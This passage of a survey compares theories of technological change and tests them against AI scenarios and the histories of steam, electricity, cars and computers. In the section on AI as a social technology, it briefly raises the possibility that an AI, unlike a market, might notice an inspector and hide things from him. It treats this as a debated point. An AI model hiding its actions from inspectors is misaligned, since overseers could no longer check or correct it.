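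|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate pressure; innovations not ready | Dutch cities move from cesspools to sewers | The existing organisations, under new rules |
| Reconfiguration | Innovations that help the regime; early additions lead to a redesign | American factories adopt mass production | The existing organisations, with new suppliers |
| Technological substitution | Strong pressure; a competing innovation is ready | Steamships replace sailing ships | Newcomers |
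| De-alignment and re-alignment | Sudden, very strong pressure from several directions; nothing is ready | Cars replace horse-drawn carriages | Whichever newcomer wins a long contest |

The Dutch sewers show how slow transformation can be. In the 1850s doctors found statistical links between disease and filth, but city councils answered to the richest 15% or so of the population, who could vote and wanted low taxes. Then industry drew workers into filthy slums, Louis Pasteur's work on microbes explained how disease spread, and more people got the vote. The Hague built its sewers in 1893, about forty years after the doctors found their evidence, and Amsterdam followed in 1914.

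Steamships, by contrast, were ready when conditions changed in their favour. The British government had subsidised them since 1838 to carry mail around the Empire. Famine and revolution in the 1840s then sent huge numbers of emigrants across the Atlantic, and the Suez Canal, which sailing ships could not use, opened in 1869. Steamships displaced sailing ships between 1870 and 1890. The builders of sailing ships tried to compete by adding masts and enlarging hulls, but most could not switch to iron and steam.

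The same conditions produce four futures for AI. Take a country where AI can do nearly all of a family doctor's desk work.

*Transformation.* The population ages and waiting times grow a little each year. A few companies run AI clinics, but nobody has settled how one should work. Patients complain, and the medical colleges gradually let AI renew prescriptions and answer routine questions under a doctor's name. Doctors keep control, and after a scandal they tighten their own rules.

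*Reconfiguration.* Doctors buy a program that writes up their notes, then one that reads scans, then one that decides which patients are urgent. Each solves a small problem. After some years the ten-minute appointment no longer makes sense, and practices reorganize their whole day around the software. Doctors still own the practices, but the suppliers' settings determine who gets seen. After a serious error, practices change supplier rather than give up the software, because they can no longer work without it.

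In the substitution scenario, AI clinics already treat 8% of patients, follow a standard design and have insurers' support when a budget crisis closes a fifth of the country's doctors' surgeries. The clinics expand to fill the gap. Doctors' associations lobby against them and offer longer opening hours, but within ten years a few clinic companies control most routine care.

In *de-alignment and re-alignment*, a war, a wave of retirements and a collapse in public finances happen at once, before any kind of AI clinic is ready. People try pharmacy kiosks, foreign chatbots, insurers' apps and village nurses who use free AI models on a laptop. For a decade, nobody agrees who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Eventually one arrangement becomes dominant, which gives control to whoever runs it.

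One theory produces all four stories, and the AI is equally capable in each. They differ because the outside pressure and the state of the niches differ. A count of disagreements between theories should therefore treat them as a single trajectory with four branches, even though readers who didn't know their source might well attribute them to different theories. The slow transformation resembles AI as Normal Technology, and the reconfiguration, in which people gradually lose control through a series of sensible purchases, resembles gradual disempowerment.

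A country may go through several of these pathways in turn. Geels and Schot expect that if pressure builds slowly, as it could with climate change, the country will start with transformation, move on to reconfiguration, and perhaps end with substitution or collapse.

### Conflict and the "social singularity"

In August 2026 Jedlička applied several of these ideas to two scenarios of gradual decline. One is Jan Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. In the other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that in both scenarios the decline reinforces itself and almost nobody resists it.

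He proposes five groups of mechanisms that could push in other directions.

- Interpretation. People respond to what they believe is happening. A sound bank fails if its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money.
- Mobilisation. People who lose work or autonomy may form movements against AI, while those who live off the AI industry organise to defend it.
- Lock-in. Early choices become hard to reverse. Railways in the United States used more than twenty incompatible track widths until the Civil War helped to make one of them standard.
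- Differences between political systems. The European Union's social protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and the looser American rules should lead to different speeds and kinds of adoption.
- Psychology. Some people will become attached to AI companions. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel against it, a response that psychologists call reactance.

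The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect weak opposition because strikes and mutinies work only while employers and states need people. The disagreement is about whether workers will organise while they can still do damage by stopping work. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier groups did. He also cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he accepts that the direct effect was often short-lived. These episodes are good evidence that people resist new machines, but not that resistance changes the result.

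Jedlička's most original idea is the social singularity, a break in social life that occurs because people expect a technological singularity. A technological singularity is the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control or understanding. The social reaction has to be strong enough to redirect AI itself, and it might prevent the technological singularity that people expected. Ordinary protest or a slow regulator wouldn't qualify, but a government taking over its leading laboratories because it expected superintelligence within a year would, even if the expectation was wrong.

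Most of this adds possible outcomes to a scenario without predicting which will occur. Attachment leads people to defend AI and reactance leads them to attack it, but Jedlička gives no rule for which will prevail. An uprising may overturn the existing order or, if it fails, strengthen it. A social singularity may stop AI development, or people may ignore the warnings and development may continue. He acknowledges that the framework is not a complete predictive model and that nobody is good at forecasting upheavals. It is a useful checklist for scenario writers, but no outcome could prove it wrong because it has a mechanism for each one.

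The idea of a social singularity does at least imply that expectations about the technology change policy before it arrives. One could set a threshold in advance, such as a six-month halt to the largest training runs in a leading country, or a change in who owns a leading laboratory. If AI took over all AI research before any such threshold was met, Jedlička's social singularity would have failed to appear when it mattered. The reasons for any halt would also need checking, since Americans who vote against a local data centre may be thinking of their electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

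### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* leave out most of what matters about AI. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he builds on work with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans to compare large language models with markets and bureaucracies. All of these help people use more information than anyone could hold in their head. A baker can respond to a bad harvest on another continent by looking at the price of flour. Officials reduce millions of lives to categories and files that a ministry can act on. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous amount of written culture into a form that people can query.

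Markets and bureaucracies have brought great benefits, but they also ruin people without anyone intending it, so the comparison is not meant to be reassuring. AI engineers sometimes compare language models to shoggoths, the monstrous servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters. Farrell replies that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too, and that people have lived among them for centuries. Shalizi has argued that the Industrial Revolution was the singularity, and Farrell adds that this singularity is still going on.

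On this view, controlling AI would mean limiting the damage it does, much as people limited the market's damage with labour laws, welfare states and competition authorities without ever aligning the market with human values. The members of the AI Futures Project could reasonably object that AI, unlike a market, might notice an inspector and hide things from him. The comparison works for AI that has no plans of its own. Whether future AI will have such plans is the main point in dispute, and calling it a social technology doesn't settle that.

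Farrell's explanation of slow adoption is easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that people need time to learn and systems have to become reliable, while Farrell emphasises political struggle over who gains and who loses. Suppose an AI system can draft an insurance company's routine letters and set its departments' budgets equally well, and mistakes in either job would cost the same. If learning and reliability are the main obstacles, the company should hand over both jobs at about the same time. If Farrell is right, handing over the budgets will take much longer, because managers would lose power. He offers few such predictions himself, and he thinks the social sciences are not yet ready to say what AI will do to politics and the economy.

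### Answers to the test questions

These theories explain direction and control more fully than speed. Jedlička's mechanisms don't have their own row because he takes them from several theories and leaves their combined effect open.

| Theory | How fast is AI deployed? | Do countries and firms converge? | Who controls it? | What does a crisis change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social construction | Haltingly until groups agree on a use, then faster | Only where similar groups hold power | The groups whose idea of AI prevails | It can create new groups and reopen settled questions |
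| Momentum | Slowly at first; later it is hard to slow down | Early regional differences can last for decades | Founders and politicians at first; later nobody can easily redirect it | A great deal in a young system, little in a mature one |
| Transition theory | It depends on outside pressure and on what is ready | Each country follows its own pathway | Existing organisations or newcomers, depending on the pathway | It helps to decide the pathway |
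| AI as a social technology | As fast as political struggles allow | No clear prediction | Whoever wins those struggles, within limits set by law | No clear prediction |

All of these theories imply that safety depends mainly on the people and rules around an AI system, and the theory of technological momentum also implies that the rules should be set early.

### Whether these theories can be wrong

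Critics complain that theories of this kind fit any outcome, and the complaint has some support in transition theory. Geels and Schot describe their pathways as ideal types that may combine, and they concede that their example of the car departs from the pathway it illustrates.

*The enactment of socio-technical transition pathways* (Geels, Kern and colleagues, 2016) made the theory more flexible still. It compared electricity in Germany and Britain between 1990 and 2014, when the share from renewable sources rose from 3.6% to 26.2% in Germany and from 1.9% to 19.1% in Britain. It classed Germany's transition as substitution, because newcomers built many small installations, and Britain's as transformation, because existing companies built large ones. It also found that each country changed course as companies and governments fought over the rules.

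Two rich countries moved towards the same kinds of energy, but different people ended up owning the equipment. AI could likewise spread at a similar speed in two countries but leave control with thousands of independent providers in one and with five in the other. A theory that covers only the pace of adoption would not explain that difference.

But if a country can switch pathways whenever its politics change, the theory rules out very little. Geels and colleagues did make one prediction, just after Britain cut its support for renewables. They thought the cuts would probably weaken the existing companies' move away from fossil fuels, but renewables supplied more than 40% of British electricity by 2020. One could reply that a company's output is different from its commitment, but the critics object to replies of this kind.

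A fair test of transition theory needs conditions that are fixed before the outcome is known. Geels and Schot's 5% threshold helps, because anyone can look up a market share in advance. Evidence could also count against their claim that regimes survive without outside pressure. If AI firms took over accountancy simply because they were cheaper, in a country with no financial crisis, shortage of accountants or change in the law, that would count against transition theory and in favour of competition. The test works only if nobody reclassifies AI as part of the landscape afterwards.

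Social construction can be tested in a similar way on companion chatbots. A researcher could choose two countries with access to the same models and record beforehand how much power parents, clinicians and AI companies have in each. If the balance of power differs greatly but people in both countries use much the same product ten years later, the groups mattered less than the theory implies.

The best evidence about momentum would come from countries that adopt the same rule at different times, such as a requirement that a human be able to overrule AI in hospitals. Hughes's theory implies that countries that act late will face higher costs, grant more exemptions and change less. If a country where AI already runs most hospital departments can introduce the rule as cheaply and thoroughly as one where AI has barely arrived, waiting does less harm than Hughes's account suggests, and governments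 can take more time to learn before they act.

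## Case histories: steam, electricity, cars and computers

Writers on AI compare it with steam, electricity, cars and computers more than with anything else, and every theory of technological change has an account of at least one of them. These accounts are weak support for the theories, because people can fit almost any theory to a history when they already know the outcome. To explain a case, a theory has to rule out something that could have happened and account for the same facts better than a rival theory does.

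The claim that organisations adapt slowly fits every technology that spread slowly, including those that did so because they weren't very useful. Slow adaptation explains a delay only if the machines were already worth buying and firms that had reorganised gained far more from them than firms that hadn't. Steam and electricity differ on this point, although people often cite them together.

### Steam

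James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later Britain still drew as much power from water as from steam, about 160,000 horsepower from each, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. His paper *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) estimated how much steam contributed to annual growth in output per worker.

Crafts's estimate combines the growth of steam power per worker, weighted by the share of national income that went to the owners of engines, with the saving from cheaper power. A horsepower cost a Lancashire mill £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. At the old price, the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 would have cost Britain about £37.7 million more, or 1.84% of its GDP. Over forty years, that comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. He made similar estimates for railways and added everything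 together.

| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in British output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked about a century after Watt's patent, and railways accounted for about two thirds of that peak. The method leaves out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in better places. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so counting them would strengthen the pattern of a late contribution.

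The delay was mainly because early steam power was expensive. In Lancashire mills, a horsepower cost as much in 1830 as in 1800. Engineers knew that high pressure would save coal, but textile mills couldn't use it economically until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. For the same work, early engines needed 30 pounds of coal, Watt's needed 12.5, high-pressure engines 5, and early twentieth-century engines 2. In the United States, steam didn't become cheaper than water in most places until the 1850s, and it overtook water as a source of power in the 1860s.

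Mill owners who switched from water to steam kept much the same shafts, belts and floor plans, so slow reorganisation, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise for AI, explains little about how steam spread. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's version of diffusion theory explains more, because they stress the inventions that a general technology needs from other industries, such as boilers in the case of steam.

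Perez's theory fits the timing of steam well. Her age of steam and railways began around 1830, railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, and steam made its largest contribution in the two decades after that. Railways, rather than better boilers, produced part of that gain, much of it on lines that overexcited investors had paid for. But Perez knew these dates when she drew up her sequence, so the fit is not a successful prediction.

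The history gives less support to Marx's link between the steam-mill and the industrial capitalist. Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, with hundreds of supervised workers, and it ran on water. Crafts cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's finding that inventors developed all the major advances in textile machinery for power sources other than steam. Heilbroner may still be right that powered machinery needs managers, but factories had managers before they used steam. Competition also didn't determine how factories treated their workers. Parliament limited the working hours of children in textile factories from 1833, and British cotton manufacturers continued to lead the world for decades.

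### From shafts to motors

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a single breakdown could stop the whole building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers moved away from this arrangement in three steps, starting in about 1883.

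1. They replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. In "group drive", each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors, and its managers could shut down any section that had no work.
3. In "unit drive", every machine had its own motor. The belts disappeared, machines could stand in the order of the work, and there was room overhead for cranes and skylights.

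Electric motors provided under 5% of the power for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first factory motors.

Manufacturers reported that driving machinery with electric motors often let them make 20% or 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These figures come from engineers' meetings, where enthusiasts did most of the talking, so they are probably too high for the average factory. Cheaper energy can't have been the main attraction, since fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

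Owners waited because their old factories still worked and they didn't want to scrap them. Toolmakers also kept designing machines for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive. Cheap electricity from large power stations wasn't widely available until around the First World War. So part of the delay had the same cause as steam's, but existing buildings, tools and habits also contributed.

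The eventual gains were very large. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured how much American manufacturing output grew beyond what extra labour and capital would explain. This growth had been below 1% a year for three decades, but exceeded 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. It accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions.

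Electricity wasn't the only possible cause of American productivity growth in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended in 1914, and by the 1920s factory wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. David and Wright think electrification and these labor market changes reinforced each other, so the American figures alone can't show how much electricity contributed.

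Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of that decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British manufacturing productivity grew 1.9% a year, up from 0.6% before the First World War but still far below the American rate. David and Wright suggest that American high schools supplied recruits who could learn new routines, whereas British apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. That supports Jeffrey Ding's emphasis on training ordinary workers and engineers. The British case also agrees with *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, which compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from electric power and gains that varied widely between countries.

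Diffusion theory thus explains the pace of American electrification better than a theory in which firms buy whatever is cheapest. But Britain caught up quickly. Some of the American delay arose because engineers had to work out how to design an electric factory, and later adopters could copy their designs. Forecasts of AI adoption based on the American experience should therefore allow for later adopters moving faster. For example, if the first hospitals to reorganise around AI need twenty years, the next thousand might need only five.

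If employers are waiting for reliable AI, as mill owners waited for better steam boilers, adoption should speed up soon after the systems improve. If AI is more like the electric motor, better models alone will have less effect than expected.

Perez's sequence does not fit this case, because manufacturing productivity surged broadly in the decade before the crash of 1929, while her theory puts the widely shared gains after the crash. She could reply that the benefits were still uneven. Productivity on American farms rose by only 14% in that decade, compared with 76% in manufacturing. Even so, gains across thirteen groups of industries are broader than her theory suggests for a period dominated by speculators.

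### Power stations in Berlin, Chicago and London

Factories bought electricity from systems that differed greatly from city to city. Thomas Hughes compared three in his 1983 book *Networks of Power*. In Chicago, Samuel Insull bought small utilities and merged them into one large system, and regulation passed from the city to the state of Illinois. In Berlin, a private company with ties to the manufacturer AEG supplied power under a contract that gave the city a share of the revenue and the right to buy the works. London had the patchwork of small local suppliers described earlier.

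The electricity systems in the three cities differed for decades, and the differences followed the laws and contracts in each place. Engineers in all three could buy or build similar generators, so if technical efficiency alone had decided the outcome, the systems should have looked alike by about 1900. Each arrangement also gained momentum, helped in London by boroughs that had their own power stations.

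All three cities eventually came to rely on large, efficient stations and regional networks, but their ownership never converged. Berlin bought its supplier in 1915, Chicago kept a private company under state regulation, and Britain nationalised the whole industry in 1948. The competition theory was therefore right about which technology would prevail, although this took several decades, but wrong about who would control it. Ownership of renewable power later diverged between Germany and Britain in much the same way.

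The social construction of technology is of limited help here because its usual method is to study what users wanted from a device. Berliners and Londoners wanted much the same thing from a light bulb, but the cities differed in who had the legal power to dig up the street. The historian Dunlavy (2025), who worked on railways and political structures, recalls losing patience with that school in the 1990s because its idea of power "seemed impoverished". Hughes's broader definition of a system avoids this problem.

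### From horses to cars

In the 1880s, horses still pulled most trams, cabs and carts. They were expensive to feed, fell ill and filled the streets with manure, while growing cities needed to move people farther every year. Frank Geels studied the shift from horses to cars in a 2005 paper covering 1860 to 1930, and his findings didn't fit his own theory very well.

In the theory's standard version, one newcomer matures in a niche and then replaces a weakened regime. The history of the car differed partly because several newcomers emerged at once, including electric trams, bicycles and three kinds of car. Of the roughly 4,200 cars that American manufacturers built in 1900, more than three quarters ran on steam or electricity.

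Second, the horse lost its position before the car was ready to replace it. Frank Sprague, whose motors had also been used in early electric factories, electrified the trams of Richmond, Virginia, in 1888. By 1902, when cars were still a luxury for the rich, 97% of American tram track was electric.

The third departure was that bicycles and trams had already changed streets and travel habits in ways that helped the car to spread. Cyclists campaigned for smooth roads and grew used to travelling when and where they liked. Trams helped to turn the street from a place where people met and children played into a route for fast traffic.

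Geels and Johan Schot later made this pattern a separate pathway, called de-alignment and re-alignment. Researchers should revise a young theory when cases don't fit it. But because this pathway came from the history of the car, that history can't also be evidence for it, and a fair test would need another technology.

A further difficulty, which Geels and Schot discuss in replying to their critics, is deciding where the established system begins and ends. A historian of tramways would say that the companies kept their rails and passengers and changed only their source of power. A historian of urban transport would see a clear substitution, with electric trams replacing horses within fifteen years. Only someone who studies road transport as a whole would see a long contest that the car won. All three accounts are accurate, but they place the same events on different pathways.

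Social construction helps explain the direction that car technology took. The electric car was clean, quiet and easy to start, and it suited short trips in town. Early buyers of petrol cars wanted to race or tour the countryside, so they put up with noise and a hand crank in return for range. Which car was better depended on what the buyer wanted to use it for. The theory is much less useful after about 1912, when an electric starter replaced the crank and mass production made petrol cars far cheaper. By then petrol cars were better at most of what either group wanted, and the competition theory explains the result more simply.

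Cars spread quickly for a technology that needed new roads, garages and laws. Americans had registered about 8,000 in 1900 and 23 million by 1929, roughly one for every five people. Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 at $850 and cut the price to below $300 by the mid-1920s. Families could buy a car without reorganising much, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors. Suburbs and supermarkets built around the car became normal only after 1945, which fits Narayanan's distinction between adoption and adaptation. This pattern suggests that AI could reach most people very quickly as a personal tool and still take decades to change their employers.

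The same dates partly support Perez's theory. Western Europeans got their cars in the postwar golden age, as it implies, but most of the American boom came before 1929.

The United States had 253 active carmakers in 1908 and only 44 in 1929, when Ford, General Motors and Chrysler made about 80% of the cars. The cost advantage of mass production explains this concentration well, but not how motorists gained control of the streets. In the 1920s motorists and car dealers, facing public anger over traffic deaths, persuaded American cities to restrict pedestrians rather than cars. The historian Peter Norton has shown how hard they had to fight for this, and engines and prices would have been much the same if they had lost.

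### Computers and the crash of 2000

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David replied by using the history of electric factories to suggest that computers might be at the stage electricity had reached around 1900, when its large productivity gains were still two decades away. He noted that only 3% of American homes had electric light at that time, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

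Later data made the comparison between computers and electricity look reasonable. David and Wright report that computers supplied 0.56% of the services American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. They estimate that the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as American manufacturing had been electrified at the start of the 20th century. They also warn against expecting computers to keep following electricity's path, because the similarity could be a coincidence and the future of computing would depend on decisions people had yet to make.

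Crafts argues instead that there was never much of a paradox. He uses estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of how much information and communications technology contributed to American productivity growth.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour (% per year) | Part due to information and communications technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
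| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

When Solow made his joke, computers and telecommunications already accounted for about half of the disappointing growth in productivity. Their contribution was nearly twice that of steam at its peak. The way American statisticians adjust for quality improvements in computers exaggerates the difference, but Crafts puts the correction at only about 0.2 percentage points. On this view, growth was slow because everything else had slowed down, and people had expected too much of computers.

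If David was right, firms should eventually have reorganised around computers and, as in the 1920s, become more productive in ways that spending on equipment couldn't account for. Productivity growth did speed up after 1995, some 25 years after the first microprocessor, but in these figures most of the improvement came from making computers more efficiently and from buying many of them. In the rest of the economy, the unexplained gains fell from 0.61% a year in 1991–1995 to 0.47% in 1996–2001. Some reorganisation probably raised productivity later, since productivity growth stayed high until about 2004 before falling back. The evidence favours Crafts on the size of the early effect and partly supports David on the delay.

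Perez's theory had its clearest test in this period, and events matched the first half of it. Investors poured money into internet companies and fibre-optic cable. The Nasdaq share index reached 5,048 in March 2000 and fell by 78% by October 2002. Bankrupt telephone companies left behind far more cable than anyone was using, and the low price of that capacity later helped firms such as Google and YouTube deliver their services. But the crash didn't lead to the change of direction that the theory predicts. The main American reform, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, dealt with fraudulent accounting, not the internet. About half of American adults were online in 2000 and about two thirds in 2005, so use kept growing at an ordinary pace, as a diffusion theorist would expect.

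Computers are also the only one of the four cases where research feedback could explain much. Engineers have used computers to design better chips since at least the 1970s. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, and Crafts notes that the age of steam had no equivalent. This growth was very fast, but the doubling time didn't get shorter. So a technology can help to improve itself for a long time without an explosion. People still did most of the research, though, so the history can't show what would happen if the technology did all of it.

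Military competition explains much of the direction computing took. The American armed forces paid for much early computing and for the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet. Rival states ended up with the same machines and protocols. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union gave up developing several of its own designs and decided to copy IBM's System/360, a clear case of forced convergence. France kept its own state-run network, Minitel, from the early 1980s until 2012, but the internet had overtaken it long before it closed.

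China and the United States run their networks on common technical standards but don't have the same control over them, since only China has a national system of censorship. Momentum theory explains the computer industry surprisingly badly. IBM dominated the market for large computers, and its customers could hardly leave, yet control of the personal computer passed to Microsoft and Intel, which supplied parts of IBM's own machine. Incumbents that were strong in the system they had built were vulnerable when a different product became important. The same might be true of today's AI companies.

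The adoption of computers in offices is hard to explain with transition theory because it is unclear what outside pressure led to it. Almost every decade has some shock that an analyst could cite, so the oil shocks and inflation of the 1970s are weak evidence of such pressure.

### Doubts about general-purpose technology

All these comparisons assume that steam, electricity and computers belong to one category, general-purpose technologies (GPTs), so that a fact about one is a clue to the next. The economic historian Alexander Field questioned this in a 2008 paper, *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* He doubted that the category had helped historians understand anything they couldn't have understood without it. Its definition is loose enough for different economists to produce very different lists, and it encourages people to credit a few famous inventions with growth that had many sources.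 Field also found that American productivity grew remarkably fast during the Depression, thanks to advances in many industries and a new network of roads.

Even supporters of the idea share some of this worry. One list that David and Wright discuss runs from the waterwheel to lasers and includes the factory system, and they remark that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. A study that ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, summarises found that electricity and the internal combustion engine together produced 30% of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. ITIF thinks this is an underestimate, because the data covered few uses of these technologies. Even if the true figure were half, the rest of the growth would have come from sources other than the two most celebrated inventions of the age.

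Calling AI a general-purpose technology also doesn't tell a government what growth to prepare for, since the category is compatible with fast growth, slow growth and a century of waiting. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the era of electrification from 1894 to 1930 and that of information technology from 1971, and find that productivity tended to grow more slowly in those eras than in others. The slower growth, like the dip in the productivity J-curve, could reflect either reorganisation or a weak technology.

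Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) object to applying the label to AI for a different reason. They think AI is a growing infrastructure, which fits Hughes's idea of a large technical system better than a label economists devised for individual technologies. If they are right, historians looking for a parallel should study factory motors less and power stations more, including their franchises, regulators and owners. The differences between Berlin, Chicago and London would then be more relevant to AI than the productivity figures of the 1920s.

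### What four histories can and can't settle

Steam, electricity, cars and computers are well known because they succeeded. Theorists of technological change rarely study the nuclear-powered merchant ship or the supersonic airliner, which also had generous funding, powerful backers and confident forecasts. A theory that attributes the car's success to its backers has to be checked against machines that had backers and failed. Without that comparison, it is impossible to know whether the features AI shares with successful technologies are also common among failed ones.

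The theorists also developed their theories from these cases. Hughes based his idea of momentum largely on electricity, Perez drew her sequence from all of the past revolutions, and David designed his account of the computer to match his account of the dynamo. Diffusion theory's fit to both electricity and computers is therefore weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. The five-country study of electric power is more informative because it applied an account based on American history to countries that hadn't been used to develop it, and the expected general boost to productivity did not appear there.

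The four histories are also not independent of one another. Car factories adopted electric motors, computers run on the grid that Insull and others built, and most of the figures come from Britain and the United States. Comparing smaller places can provide more evidence from the same history. Petralia (2018) points out that most evidence on general-purpose technologies is national, which makes it hard to connect economic change with the spread of any one of them. He cites one exception, a study of American counties that found that adopting the Corliss engine, a much-improved steam engine, increased population growth. The comparison of three cities' power systems is useful for the same reason.

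The table gives a judgement on how each theory does, and it would look somewhat different if another historian filled it in.

| Theory | Steam | Electricity | Cars | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Explains the eventual switch from water, but not factory law | Right about large grids, wrong about ownership | Explains why few carmakers survived | Explains convergence on the same machines, but not censorship |
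| Research feedback | Little to explain | Little to explain | Little to explain | Fits rapid improvement; no acceleration followed |
| Diffusion | Weak on reorganisation, better on complementary inventions | Strong on the American delay, weaker on Britain's speed | Buyers were quick, towns slow | Partly right about the delay |
| Investment cycles | Good on timing | Wrong: the surge came before the crash | Fits Europe better than America | Right about the crash, wrong so far about what followed |
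| Social construction | Little to add | Weak on legal and political power | Explains the early choice between engines | Little to add on pace or ownership |
| Momentum | Little to add | Strong on control | Helps once roads and suburbs exist | Wrong about IBM |
| Transition theory | Fits steamships, an early case for the theory | Depends on how one defines the system | Needed a new pathway | Doesn't identify the pressure |

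Theories of pace and theories of control rarely offer rival explanations for the same cell of the table, which is a practical reason to combine them. In every case, people were still deciding who would control the technology long after its basic design had settled. London's electricity supply changed ownership after more than sixty years, and American cities decided who had priority in the street when millions of cars were already using it. Early choices mattered, but governments kept making major ones far later than a strict reading of momentum would allow.

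## Statistical evidence on invention, adoption and long waves

Researchers who count hundreds of inventions, or compare dozens of technologies across more than a hundred countries, rely less on famous cases than historians of steam and electricity do. They still have to decide what counts as an invention and when each one began, and those decisions affect their results more than one might expect.

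### Inventions with more than one inventor

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any single inventor, though nobody can know in advance what it will be. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from accidents or errors.

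Lists like these do not show what share of inventions were duplicated. Ogburn and Thomas looked for duplicates and did not count the inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that come closer to a full count and find far fewer duplicates.

In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said a rival had beaten them to a result at some point, but only 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, rivals would finish first on about 2.5% of projects. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, though for only one field. Structural biologists usually deposit each finished protein model in a confidential database before publishing, so their count of competing projects is nearly complete. Between 1999 and 2017, two or more teams independently worked on the same or a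 closely related structure for 2.9% of proteins.

The figure is much lower for patents. Until 2013 the US patent office gave a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, so it had to settle disputes about who came first. Its 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 imply that about 0.02% of patents had duplicates. This is probably an underestimate, since an inventor who hears that a rival has already applied may never file.

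Clancy calculated how likely an idea is to remain unpublished at such rates if a researcher abandons it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2% a year, the probability that nobody has done so after twenty years is 67% (0.98^20). At 3% a year it is 54% (0.97^20), and at 10% it is 12%. The 10% rate is illustrative, but important ideas do attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group.

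Lemley could be right about famous inventions even though most patents and papers have no duplicate, because famous inventions tend to be ones that many people were already trying to make. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them and it may be a long time before anyone tries again.

Duplicate invention is weaker evidence about the direction of technology. Thomas Edison in the United States, Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia all developed electric lamps, so the invention didn't depend on Edison. But all three drew on the same international science and were trying to solve the same problem. Their similar results can't show what inventors with different science or different customers would have made, and didn't affect who would own the power stations in Berlin, Chicago and London.

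### Societies that developed apart

A better test of direction is what happens when inventors are separated, as scientists were in the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, whose study Clancy also reviews, compared the titles of scientific papers. Before 1914, American titles resembled German ones about as closely as they resembled one another. American and German titles then grew less alike every year until the war ended, and afterwards the gap stopped growing but did not fully close. The change was quick, but titles reveal topics rather than discoveries, and some scientists must have switched to military problems.

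The Cold War lasted much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematics in Moscow whose subjects few Americans studied. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. Clancy doubts that renewed contact greatly improved mathematics as a whole, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important ideas or had managed to exchange them.

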